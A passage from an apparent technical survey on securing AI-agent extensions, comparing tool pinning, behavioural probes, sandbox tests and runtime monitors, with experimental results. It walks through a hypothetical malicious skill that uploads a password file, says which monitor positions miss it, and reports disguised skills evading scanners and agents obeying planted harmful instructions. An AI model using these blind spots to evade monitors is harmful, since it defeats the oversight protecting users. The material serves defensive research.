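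Clients could ask for renewed consent only when a change gives a tool more power. Ordinary compatibility checks don't reliably identify such changes. Suppose an update gives get_weather an optional setting that saves the forecast to a file. All the old calls still work, so the update counts as compatible, but the tool can now write to the user's disk. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined releases of 45 server packages and found such changes in 20 of 228 pairs of successive releases, all from six servers. This was a pilot study and does not estimate how common such changes are in general. Every consent rule it compared would also have required a prompt for each of the 907 tools that the updates added, so new tools may cause more prompts than changes to old ones.

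*Same Name, Different Server* recommends asking for consent again when a server moves to another host. This would interrupt few people, since only 370 servers moved in the registry's first eleven months. The paper also recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and publish the differences between them, so that each client does not have to keep its own record.

As with the Paperclip copies, pinning protects users only from changes after the first approval.

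### When to scan again

A registry also has to decide whether to repeat its own scans when something changes, on a fixed schedule, or most often for the extensions that have changed most in the past. Bharti's data can be used to compare these options for a scanner that reads server descriptions.

| Reason for a new scan | Scans needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **The description's hash has changed** | About 39 a day | Misses changes outside the description |
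| **Weekly schedule** | About 2,700 a day | A changed description can go unchecked for a week |
| **Monthly schedule** | About 630 a day | A changed description can go unchecked for a month |
| **Past changes, most active 5%** | 609 servers in the test | Finds only about 20% of known servers whose description changes |

The last approach sounds efficient because past changes predict future ones. Among servers present throughout the panel, 13.8% of those that had changed their description in the first half changed it in the second, compared with 2.8% of the others.

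To test the approach, Bharti ranked servers by their changes in the first 44 days and counted how many later changes the top 5% would have covered. Only 613 of the 12,193 servers had changed their description by then, so the top 5%, or 609 servers, included nearly all of them. This list included 19.3% of the known servers whose description later changed, and a second test with a 60-day history gave 21.5%. About half of all the servers that changed were new and had no history to rank, so the list covered only 9–12% of the total.

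Bharti therefore recommends a new scan whenever the hash changes, with a regular scan of the whole registry as a backup. Bharti runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers, but this advice follows from data that anyone can download and check. A registry can compare hashes easily because it already holds every record. Checking the definitions on remote servers the same way would mean connecting to each server regularly, and some would require a login.

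A scanner also needs an up-to-date copy of the registry. When Bharti checked the 18,543 verdicts the scanner was showing in July 2026, 747 of them (4%) were about descriptions that the registry no longer published. In 368 cases, the description had changed after the scan. The other 379 verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. The scanner now marks such verdicts as stale and issues no verdicts from copies more than 24 hours old.

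Scanning an extension again soon after it changes may still miss an important change. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on skills before and after 876 changes meant to improve security. The number of serious warnings stayed the same in 72% of cases with Cisco's scanner and 82% with Snyk's, and sometimes it rose. The results do not show whether many of the changes achieved little or the scanners failed to detect the improvement. Either way, comparing the number of warnings before and after an update is a poor way to judge the update.

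### Changes that leave the definition the same

A hash of a tool definition covers only the definition's text, so it stays the same if the operator of the weather server changes only the code that answers calls.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives examples from ordinary releases of real servers. DBHub, a server for working with databases, has a read-only mode. In version 0.22.2, one call changed the database even in that mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five test runs. The definition did not show the difference. The newer version was safer here, but a client that pinned only the definition would also have missed a return to the older one.

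GitHub's MCP server is another example. If an agent asks it to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. The tool's definition changed between these versions, so comparing hashes of the definition would have detected the change. But an agent that prepared the call for version 1.4 and sent it to version 1.3 could publish private code by accident.

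A client can also pin a local server's package to guard against such changes, but it can only examine what a remote server does.

### Checking a tool by its answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, describe a way to do this. Their method sends a tool test calls, called probes, and compares its answers with answers recorded when the tool was approved:

1. At approval, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid calls from the tool's input format, including extreme values and the different options. It stores the tool's answers.
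2. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the remaining fields in a fixed order.
3. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID secretly picks some of the stored probes at random and sends them to every server that claims to offer it.
4. It gives each new answer a distance from the stored one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If one of four simple fields has changed, the distance is 0.25. It then averages the distances for each server.
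5. It chooses the server with the smallest average distance.

ProbeID abstains from choosing a server if even the closest server's answers are too far from the stored ones, or if the two closest servers are too similar to tell apart. The client can then ask the user or block the call.

The number of probes needed depends on three things: the number of candidate servers N, the accepted chance of error δ, and the margin γ. The margin is the gap in true average distance between the genuine tool and the closest wrong one. If the genuine tool is among the candidates and the probes are independent random draws, ProbeID picks correctly with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of probes m satisfies

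m > (2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ).

The choice is correct if every measured average is within γ/2 of its true value. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of one average being further off than that is at most 2 × exp(−mγ²/2). With N candidates, the chance that any average is too far off is at most N times this bound. Setting this total below δ and solving for m gives the formula.

For 9 candidates, a 5% chance of error and a margin of 0.5, the formula gives 8 × ln(360) ≈ 47.1, so 48 probes are enough. Each candidate has to answer all 48, which makes 432 calls. Doubling the number of candidates to 18 would raise the number of probes only to 53, but halving the margin to 0.25 would raise it to 189.

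When a tool changes after approval, there is usually only one server to check, the one the user already trusts, and it may no longer be the genuine tool. ProbeID then checks only whether the server's answers are close enough to the stored ones. By the paper's bound for this case, 30 probes are enough to refuse a changed tool with at least 95% probability when the margin is 0.5. However, many of the changed tools in the tests described below had margins under 0.2, because each change affected only one field in a longer answer. Counting each answer as either the same or different made the margins four to five times larger, but this stricter comparison works less well for tools whose answers normally vary.

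### Tools that changed despite fixed versions

Chen and colleagues also used recorded probes to find out how real tools change. They picked 59 read-only tools on 16 published servers, kept each server at the same version, and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools returned answers that differed from the originals by more than the tool's normal variation.

Three of the seven belonged to a weather server and had changed because the weather changed. A fourth recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers drifted steadily from the originals and after 55 days had nothing in common with them, although the server's version was still the same. The researchers think the outside service behind the tool had changed.

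The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers depend on an input-checking library, and their settings allowed any release of it within a wide range. The reinstall brought in a different release, which changed the wording of the error messages. This change was harmless, but a malicious release could arrive the same way. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency, would prevent this.

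The researchers found no sign of malice in any of the seven cases. They had selected servers from reputable publishers, so 7 in 59 is not an estimate of the rate among MCP servers in general. The cases do show that a fixed version number does not guarantee that a server's behaviour will stay the same.

ProbeID's own decision rule would have caught fewer of these changes. With at most 32 probes per tool and the stricter comparison, it would have refused three of the seven. Three others had a single recorded probe, too few for the rule to refuse them, and the last gave answers that varied too much.

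### ProbeID with a working agent

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced these servers with altered ones that had identical tool definitions but sometimes gave wrong answers. They later repeated every call on the original servers to find the wrong answers. They called a task tainted if the agent had received at least one wrong value.

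| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| **Tainted tasks** | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| **Calls with wrong answers** | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| **Calls refused** | 0 | 102 |

The numbers of tainted tasks were the same in all three runs. With the original servers, ProbeID refused nothing, so it raised no false alarms. The benchmark's usual measure of task success was perfect throughout, even when the agent had received wrong values. Someone who checks only whether an agent finishes its work could therefore miss such a change.

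All the remaining wrong answers came from two tools whose probes never reached the altered behaviour. One calculates with a table of numbers that the agent must create first. The probes referred to tables that had not been created, so the original and altered servers both correctly replied that the table did not exist. The other tool converts units in batches, and ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it. Additional random probes of the same kind would not have helped with either tool, but probes written by someone who knows how the tools work might have.

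The checks also needed many calls, with ProbeID making 126,428 probe calls while the agent worked in the run shown in the table. With the stricter comparison and at most 32 probes per check, it needed 8,412 calls, and 8 of the 16 tasks were tainted. The researchers chose those settings after seeing earlier results and ran them only once, so the reduction in calls is clearer than the one-task difference.

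### What probes cannot detect

ProbeID compares a tool's current answers with its past ones, so it cannot show whether the tool was safe to begin with or distinguish a harmful change from a legitimate one. In a separate test, one version of its decision rule rejected every legitimate update that changed the tool's answers. After a rejection like this, someone has to review the update and record new answers.

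The method suits calculators better than weather services. The correct answer for Oslo changes every hour, so get_weather's answers would often differ from the stored ones even if the server had not changed. ProbeID could ignore the temperature, but then it would not detect a server that reported false temperatures.

Some tools are also risky to probe. Probing a tool that sends e-mail would send a real message, so Chen and colleagues probed only read-only tools and isolated copies that they could reset. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who learns about the probes and adapts to them.

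Finally, probes can detect only changes that appear in a tool's responses. If postmark-mcp's responses to the agent stayed the same when it began copying e-mail to its publisher, probes would not have revealed the copying.

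## Experiments with sandbox tests and runtime monitors

Probes examine only a tool's answers, but sandbox tests and runtime monitors can also record the files an extension opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. In experiments published in 2026, two sandbox tests caught 88% to 99.5% of undisguised malicious skills, with few false alarms. Monitors that run during real work can also react to later changes, but so far they have stopped a smaller share of attacks.

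### Where a monitor can observe a theft

Suppose a malicious version of meeting-notes tells the agent to run a script called "prepare" before making the PDF. The script reads the user's password file, uploads it to an outside server over an encrypted connection and prints "ready". A monitor's position determines whether it can detect or stop this.

| Position | What it records | What it can block in time | What it misses |
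|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's tool calls** | Each call, the user's request and the conversation | Any call, before it runs | What a script does after it starts |
| **Gateway in front of MCP servers** | Calls to the servers and their answers | A call, or an answer before the model reads it | Shell commands, local files and the servers' own actions |
| **Operating system** | Programs started, files opened and connections made | Any of these operations | The user's request, and events on other machines |
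| **Network traffic** | Addresses, times and amounts of data | Connections to unapproved addresses | Encrypted contents and damage on the user's own machine |
| **Model reading the record of a run** | Whatever the record contains | Nothing, if it reads the record afterwards | Anything missing from the record |

A monitor inside the agent's software has the most context. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification without measurements, Errico (2026) prefers this position for judging whether an action fits the user's request. In the theft, however, the monitor receives only the command that starts the script, and that command doesn't mention passwords. The monitor could still refuse to run unreviewed scripts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar skill whose script uploads the user's private login keys. The agent's log contains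 one command that ended successfully, while the operating system's log shows a program opening the key file and then connecting to the attacker's server.

A gateway relays messages between the agent and its MCP servers. If the agent put the passwords into a call to a remote tool, the gateway would receive the full text and could block the call. But it receives nothing when a local script uploads the file directly. According to Errico, a gateway also lacks the user's original request unless the agent's software passes it on. It can still keep a log of tool calls. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that the MCP specification does not require one.

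Every program opens files and makes connections through requests to the operating system, called system calls. A monitor at this level can detect both the reading of the password file and the upload, and can refuse either one. Deciding when to refuse is hard, because a backup tool that the user had installed to copy the password file would make the same two requests. Errico therefore recommends using system-call monitoring to enforce fixed prohibitions, alongside another monitor that has more context.

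A network monitor would record a connection to an unfamiliar server and could block it if the address was not on an approved list. Encryption would hide the contents of an upload, so the monitor could not distinguish a password file from a crash report unless the organisation decrypted its own traffic.

A language model that reads only the agent's log after the run has just one successful command to assess. If the record includes system calls, the model can connect the password file to the upload and recognise that writing minutes requires neither. Bühler and colleagues warn that models used this way can give inconsistent answers and miss details. Reviewing the run afterwards is also too late to stop the theft. Some systems ask a model about each tool call before it runs, but the model has no information about what happens inside the script.

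In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor's position matters. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as a rule to run the tests before saving a change. An agent produced 190 records of work, 114 of which contained a violation, and the researchers replayed them with different monitors. ActPlane, which works in the operating system, detected 77.2% of the violations. The other three monitors worked on tool calls and detected 34–40%; one was a language model, one used pattern rules and one traced data between calls. These three did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but they caught almost no violations hidden inside a program that looked harmless from outside.

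ActPlane also interfered wrongly with 18 of the 76 records that broke no rule, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three. The researchers had made these records resemble violations, so wrong interference is probably less common in ordinary work. In 17 of the 18 cases, a model had translated the written rule into a technical one that was too broad. The experiment tested project rules rather than malicious extensions, so it is better evidence about what a monitor can observe from each position than about how well it stops malware.

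### SkillDetonate and its marked decoys

In a sandbox, a tester can let a theft finish because no real secrets are exposed. AgentSpy does this in a small virtual machine and compares each system call with fixed rules. The rules cover reading secrets, changing files outside the work folder, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting unapproved addresses.

Bühler and colleagues tested these rules on five attacks, running each one five times. The agent carried out the harmful step in 18 of the 25 runs, and AgentSpy flagged 14 of those. It raised no alerts in the other 7 runs or in 25 runs without the malicious instruction. All four misses involved the same attack, which changed a setting inside the permitted folder, and the change would do harm only later.

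Rules about single system calls cannot show whether the data a program sent out was the data it had read. SkillDetonate, the sandbox test in *Cloak and Detonate*, traces the data as well:

1. An agent runs the skill in a sandbox. A layer between the programs and the disk answers every request for a file, and passes the skill's own files through unchanged.
2. If a program asks for a sensitive file, such as the password file, the layer returns a unique marker like #data1 instead of the contents. It answers requests for other files outside the skill as if those files did not exist.
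3. After a program reads a marker, SkillDetonate treats every file that the program writes as marked, along with any program that reads those files. The trace continues even if a program compresses or encrypts the data.
4. The model never receives the secret, only the marker. If #data1 later appears in one of the model's commands or messages, it must have come from the password file.
5. SkillDetonate checks the recorded actions against two policies and gives a verdict of malicious or safe.

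The confidentiality policy forbids sending marked data to any network address outside a trusted list. It is narrower than a ban on all sends after a secret is read, which is the kind of rule Schneider showed a monitor can enforce. A skill may read a secret and still send unrelated data, as long as the two can be told apart in the trace. The integrity policy restricts changes to the machine. Once the agent has read the skill, the agent may write only to approved folders, and the skill may not install, download or run programs from untrusted sources.

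In the meeting-notes theft, the script would request the password file, receive the worthless marker #data1 instead, and upload it to the attacker. The upload would break the confidentiality policy.

The tracing mainly prevents false alarms. When the researchers removed it, SkillDetonate still caught almost all of the benchmark attacks, but its false-alarm rate on unaltered harmless skills rose from 2% to 20%. Without tracing, it could not distinguish a skill that uses a secret and the network for separate purposes from one that sends the secret out over the network.

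The researchers compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with an agent that they simply asked whether each skill was malicious. These are the results for skills in their original form.

| | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent asked for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark attacks detected** | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| **Real-world malicious skills detected** | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
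| **Harmless skills wrongly flagged** | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| **Time per skill** | 153 seconds | 21 seconds | 38 seconds |

The scanner did better on the real-world skills. These came from the public-source part of MalSkillBench, which contains a lot of reused material. Disguising these skills reduced the scanner's detection rate to about 10%, while SkillDetonate's stayed above 83%. The results therefore support using the sandbox test mainly against attackers who try to disguise their skills.

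SkillDetonate's 2% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 50 skills, so the true rate could be around 10%. The real-world test used 622 of the 703 available skills, because the researchers kept only those whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all of the other 81, its detection rate would have been about 78%.

Most of the misses in the real-world test happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no harmful behaviour to record. A cautious model in the sandbox can therefore make a skill look safe for users whose own model is less cautious. In other cases, the skill needed a server that had shut down or an account that the sandbox did not have. A few tests ran past the 15-minute limit. The researchers suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill. This would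 expose more harmful steps, but the results would be less representative of what an ordinary agent would do.

### SkillSentry and its test of cause

SkillDetonate uses a configured list of sensitive files for its decoys. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, create decoys to suit each skill and also test whether the skill caused the harm:

1. A language model uses the skill's description, the user's input and the operator's rules to decide what the skill needs for its job. A skill cannot widen this boundary by asking for more access.
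2. SkillSentry reads the skill's files for behaviour that might cross the boundary and makes a test plan for each suspicion. A reviewing model discards plans that the files do not support.
3. It builds two simulated environments that differ only in one decoy, the smallest addition that the suspected behaviour needs in order to occur. If a run reveals another condition, the next test can add it.
4. An agent does the same task in both environments, once with the skill and once without it.
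5. SkillSentry removes any effect that also occurs without the skill. It then checks that the remaining effects were completed, that the skill's files explain them and that the job did not require them.

For the malicious meeting-notes skill, suppose that the script looks for a password file and does nothing unusual if there is none. The four runs would go like this:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
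|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary folder** | The agent writes the minutes | The agent writes the minutes |
| **Folder with a decoy password file** | The agent writes the minutes | The agent writes the minutes, and the script uploads the decoy |

The upload happens only when both the skill and the decoy are present. If the agent had also uploaded the file without the skill, SkillSentry would not have attributed the upload to the skill.

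SkillSentry labels a skill "unsafe", "no verified violation" or "unresolved". If the agent never reaches the suspicious step, SkillSentry labels the skill "unresolved", whereas SkillDetonate would label it safe.

According to its text, the skill oura-briefing asks for confirmation before deleting temporary files. An agent that only read the skill accepted this claim. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the skill was on. The benchmark labels this skill harmful, although the missing confirmation could also be a programming mistake.

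| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **HarmfulSkillBench** | 99.5% | No harmless skills in the set |
| **SkillTrustBench** | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| **MalSkillBench** | 94.7% | 97.7% |

On SkillTrustBench, Cisco's scanner with a language model was about as sensitive as SkillSentry, at 97.0%, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless skills. But Skill Vetter, a set of review instructions for an agent that reads the whole skill, did slightly better than SkillSentry on MalSkillBench, with 98.7% sensitivity and 96.1% specificity. The scanner from Gandhi and colleagues also came close to SkillSentry's results on SkillTrustBench without running the skills. Careful reading can evidently match sandbox testing on some collections of undisguised skills.

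SkillSentry depends heavily on source analysis. When Li and colleagues removed that analysis and ran the skills on unguided tasks, SkillSentry found only 8% of the harmful skills on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. Ordinary tasks seldom create the conditions that a hidden behaviour needs. SkillDetonate found far more without guided test plans, probably because its agent was following the skill's own instructions and many of the real-world skills openly told the agent to install malware.

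Without the comparison to runs that did not use the skill, SkillSentry's average false-alarm rate on the two mixed test sets rose from 3.2% to 10%, because it flagged skills for things the agent would have done anyway.

Sandbox tests and runtime monitors take more computing than a scan. On a sample of 200 skills from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took 119 seconds and about 188,000 input tokens per skill. Cisco's scanner with a language model took 51 seconds and about 9,000 tokens.

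### What a single sandbox test leaves out

SkillDetonate and SkillSentry both run before installation, so like scanners they would have found nothing malicious in the early Paperclip copies or in AIR's skill before its linked page changed. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that skill instructions can also arrive in an MCP server's responses during use, after any pre-installation test has ended.

Even if nothing changes, one run may not be typical. In the AgentSpy experiment, the agent skipped the harmful step in 7 of 25 runs (28%). If each run independently had a 28% chance of skipping the step, three runs would all skip it about 2% of the time. Repeating the test helps less when an agent refuses a particular instruction every time.

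An agent may also complete the task without using much of the skill. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 14 of them, at least one run had ignored some or all of the skill's files. If the harmful instruction is in a file the agent ignored, a successful run is weak evidence that the skill is safe.

Rare triggers are another problem. If a tool misbehaves on a fraction φ of its possible inputs, m random inputs will reveal this with probability

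1 − (1 − φ)^m.

If a tool misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, a test with n independent inputs has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of triggering the misbehaviour at least once. With 32 inputs, that chance is about 97% for a tool that misbehaves on one input in ten, but only 28% for one that misbehaves on one in a hundred. Chen and colleagues found that their results followed this formula when they compared a live addition tool with an altered copy. A sandbox test of a skill usually includes far fewer than 32 tasks. Source analysis like SkillSentry's can improve the odds by choosing inputs that are likely to trigger the misbehaviour, but only if the triggering condition is visible in the skill's files.

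The operator of a remote server can make it return true answers for the first 20 calls and false ones after that. The server would pass any test of 20 calls or fewer, and testers usually cannot see the condition that triggers the change.

### Comparing a server with its earlier answers

In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) studied servers that return true answers before step N and altered answers from step N onwards. They built 360 tasks about finance, navigation, web browsing and software repositories, and gave them to agents based on six language models. Each agent could make up to 15 tool calls.

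Their monitor, SHIELD, sits between the agent and the server. It uses the server's early answers to build a baseline, which records details such as the usual fields, the number of records and the normal range of each number. It then checks later answers in three stages:

1. A quick structural check looks for empty answers, missing values and other obvious departures from the baseline.
2. A statistical check looks for unusual numbers, added or removed fields, and unexpected numbers of records.
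3. A language model can compare the new answer with an earlier one and with the user's task.

SHIELD blocks an answer if any stage raises a serious enough flag. The main results rely on the first two stages, which need no language model.

Suppose get_weather has been reporting temperatures between 2 and 9 degrees for Oslo, always with a wind speed. SHIELD would probably flag an answer of 60 degrees or one without a wind speed. It would probably pass a false report of 5 degrees, because 5 is within the normal range.

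An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false value without flagging it. The table shows the success rates for all six models together.

| Tasks | Without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| **Web browsing** | 70.6% | 26.8% |
| **Finance** | 73.8% | 28.9% |
| **Navigation** | 63.7% | 50.7% |
| **Software repositories** | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| **All tasks** | 69.5% | 42.7% |

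SHIELD helped least with software repositories, whose long and varied answers make it harder to establish a normal range. It was also weak against attacks in which the server returned genuine data about the wrong company or place, which succeeded 90.6% of the time without SHIELD and 74.0% with it. Attacks that withheld data almost always succeeded by the study's measure, because SHIELD could detect the missing data but not restore it. The overall 42.7% therefore includes some cases in which SHIELD detected the attack but the agent still could not do its task.

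Most of the successful attacks gave the agent false information rather than stealing secrets. Even without SHIELD, one of the two kinds of attack aimed purely at stealing data succeeded in only 5–11% of cases, depending on the model. All the tasks involved looking things up, so the study does not show how well SHIELD would protect an agent that makes payments or deletes files.

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of harmless answers on average. At that rate, an agent that made 500 harmless calls a day would get nearly 40 false alarms, and each blocked answer could interrupt its work.

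Like pinning, SHIELD is little help if the server was dishonest from the start. It also builds a new baseline in each session, so if a server changes between sessions, the new baseline will reflect the changed behavior. Keeping the baseline between sessions could expose such a change, but it would also produce alarms after legitimate updates. ProbeID keeps answers from the time of approval, but it checks only its stored test calls, while SHIELD checks the answers the agent actually uses.

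### Blocking harmful actions during real work

SHIELD checks what the agent receives. Other monitors limit what the agent and its programs can do, so they can stop some harm even when false or malicious input looks normal.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that asked an agent to do something unsafe. Before each task, a language model read the task's description and wrote rules for the operating system to enforce. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of those, or 74%. Most of the remaining harm was in messages, file contents or services such as databases, which ActPlane's rules did not cover. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it.

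This result may not carry over to malicious extensions. The task description included the harmful action, so the model could write a rule against it in advance. A request for meeting minutes gives no hint that a script will look for passwords. A general ban on reading the password file would still work, but only if someone had thought to add it.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a monitor that records the user's request and checks whether the agent's system calls are consistent with it. Argus uses fixed checks for common cases and analyses the meaning of an action when those checks are not enough. In the meeting-notes theft, it might stop the script because writing minutes does not require a password file.

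Argus blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks across four models, while agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness on tasks. The attacks came from instructions hidden in material the agent read, such as web pages, rather than from installed extensions. An extension's output can carry similar instructions, but a malicious skill may be harder to catch because the user chose to install it and its actions can look like part of the job.

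Argus stops only the process that broke the rule, tells the agent why, and lets it try another way. It ends the whole session only after repeated violations. Zheng and colleagues found that when ActPlane explained why it had refused an action, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of the detected violations, compared with 31.4% when it refused without explanation.

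## Studies that check the same extensions both ways

Most experiments so far have tested scanners and monitors on different extensions, so their error rates are hard to compare. Four studies from 2026 examined the same skills both by reading them and by running an agent with them. The two methods often gave different results. Some differences come from errors, but many arise because the studies counted different things as bad: malicious behaviour, risky capabilities, forbidden actions or mistakes in the instructions.

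### Malicious skills, scanned and then used

*AgentTrap* contains 141 tasks, each with an ordinary user request and an installed skill. The skill is malicious in 91 tasks and harmless in 50. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding harmful steps to popular harmless skills. In one task, the user asks for a test e-mail and the skill's template adds a hidden recipient. The tasks run in a sandbox with fake accounts and passwords. The researchers specified in advance what would count as a successful attack.

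The researchers first had six scanners read the skills. Four were based on earlier research or existing products, one was VirusTotal, and one was a language-model judge that the researchers wrote.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **The researchers' own judge** | 80 of 91 | 2 of 50 |
| **SkillScan, with a language model** | 50 of 91 | 4 of 50 |
| **MalBench, with a language model** | 44 of 91 | 3 of 50 |
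| **MalBench, rules only** | 31 of 91 | 7 of 50 |
| **Cisco, rules only** | 26 of 91 | 5 of 50 |
| **VirusTotal** | 0 of 91 | 0 of 50 |

The best outside scanner missed 41 malicious skills, a result the researchers emphasise, but their own judge missed only 11. Most of these attacks were therefore recognisable from the files. The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, with a prompt based on known attacks and expert analysis of plausible ones. The same team wrote the attacks and the prompt, so the judge might do worse on other people's attacks.

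The researchers then had agents do the tasks. Eight models worked with a few basic tools and no other agent software, a setup the table calls "plain". Four of them also worked inside a full coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex CLI. "No sign" covers runs in which the agent never reached the harmful step, or reached it but left no evidence of harm or refusal.

| Model | Software | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | No sign | Inconclusive |
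|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | Plain | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| **Claude Haiku** | Plain | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | Plain | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.3 Codex** | Plain | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| **Tencent HY3 Preview** | Plain | 48 | 1 | 30 | 12 |
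| **Qwen3-Coder-Next** | Plain | 58 | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| **GLM 5.1** | Plain | 73 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | Plain | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The researchers also ran two models in OpenClaw, but those runs were unstable, and the researchers do not treat the results as reliable. The published counts for those runs add up to 100 tasks instead of 91.

Claude Code appears to make Haiku much less safe, but 56 of Haiku's plain runs were inconclusive. Sonnet reached the harmful step more often in Claude Code, so successful and blocked attacks both nearly doubled. Of the attacks that either succeeded or were blocked, 17 of 47 succeeded in plain runs (36%) and 33 of 89 succeeded in Claude Code runs (37%). Claude Code therefore seems to have changed how much of each skill Sonnet used more than how well Sonnet resisted attacks.

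Sonnet was the only model that blocked many attacks. It was also the only one that refused harmless tasks, 5 of the 50 in the plain setting. When the researchers gave it the profile of a user who dislikes security checks, it blocked 52 attacks in Claude Code instead of 56, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kimi carried out 75 of the 91 attacks and SkillScan missed 41, so Kimi must have carried out at least 25 of the attacks that SkillScan missed. In those cases neither the scanner nor the model would have protected the user. The totals do not show which of the skills that the scanners missed were blocked by agents.

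These numbers measure what may happen after a scan misses a malicious skill. They do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because the researchers balanced the tasks across 16 kinds of harm. The runs also had no separate security monitor, so they do not show how much of the harm a monitor would prevent.

### Running skills whether or not they look suspicious

Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their 6,309 skills, regardless of what the scan had found, whereas *From Instructions to Exploits* tested only flagged ones. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 used each skill in a sandbox, and a separate model, nearly always from another company, assessed the record of the run.

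They counted signs of malicious intent separately from risks, such as access to private data combined with a way to send it out.

| Flagged by | Signs of malice | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading and running** | 11 | 978 |
| **Reading only** | 292 | 1,653 |
| **Running only** | 33 | 708 |
| **Total** | 336 | 3,339 |

Reading the skills without running them would have missed 33 of the 336 flagged for malice (10%) and 708 of the 3,339 flagged for risk (21%). If the skills had only been run, 292 of those flagged for malice (87%) and 1,653 of those flagged for risk (50%) would have been missed.

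These are shares of the flagged skills, not of skills confirmed to be bad. The runs produced only three kinds of malice warning, and two were already known to cause false alarms. Human review of the flagged skills was incomplete, so the study gives no precision figure. Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner. The researchers had no outside labels to check the scanner against.

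Most skills also ran only once, without a skill-free control run like SkillSentry's, so an action in the record may be part of the agent's normal behavior. In a smaller group that had control runs, the agent used the shell and read environment settings in every control run. Pandey and colleagues point out that each runtime flag is tied to that skill's own record, but they cannot tell which flags the agent would have caused without the skill. A single run also exercises only part of a skill, which lowers the count. The count of 708 risky skills found only by running them could therefore be too high or too low.

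Reading the skills' files and running the skills tended to find different risks. Reading found unvetted third-party components in 703 skills, while running found them in one. Running found problems spreading beyond the component where they started in 730 skills, compared with 526 for reading. An unpinned library is easy to spot in a file but leaves no trace in a run that never loads it. Half of the skills could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so during the test. One group of skills included a setup script that permanently changes the agent's settings. The agent never ran it because none of the skills' files referred to it, and the scanner had no rule for such scripts.

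It is tempting to use the overlap to estimate how many malicious skills both methods missed. If they looked for the same thing and made independent mistakes, the estimate would be

292 × 33 / 11 = 876,

or about 15% of the unflagged skills. But when reviewers read every file in 140 skills chosen at random from those rated benign, they found no missed threats. At a rate of 15%, they should have found about 20. Pandey and colleagues also reject the assumption behind the formula, because each method finds more of some problems and fewer of others.

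The review of 140 skills indicates, with 95% confidence, that less than about 2.1% of the skills rated benign are malicious. The scan could still have missed up to about 125 malicious skills, compared with the 338 it rated suspicious or malicious.

The difference between malice and capability is much larger than that uncertainty. Of the 1,621 skills with the most serious exposure, 1,306 (81%) had a benign verdict. A registry that scans only for malice would pass nearly all of those 1,306, even if it made no mistakes.

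### Harmless skills that give forbidden instructions

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) searched 66,192 ClawHub skills from the public dataset that accompanies the study by Koc and colleagues. All three scanners and ClawScan had rated 29,257 of them clean. Of these, 705 (2.4%) contained instructions for the agent to do something that many organisations would not let it do unattended. Whether to allow such a skill depends on the organisation that uses it.

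In 658 of the 705 skills, the instructions had the agent download a program and run it immediately. This is a common way to install software, and in one typical case the program was a company's ordinary installer. Most of the remaining skills accessed credentials or deleted data.

Taneja and Weber cite two sets of security controls to support their claim that many organisations forbid such actions. A control from the Center for Internet Security requires technical measures that allow only authorised scripts to run. One from the US standards agency NIST requires organisations to set and enforce rules for installing software. Taneja and Weber did not ask organisations how they apply these controls to agents, so it is unknown how many would forbid the actions.

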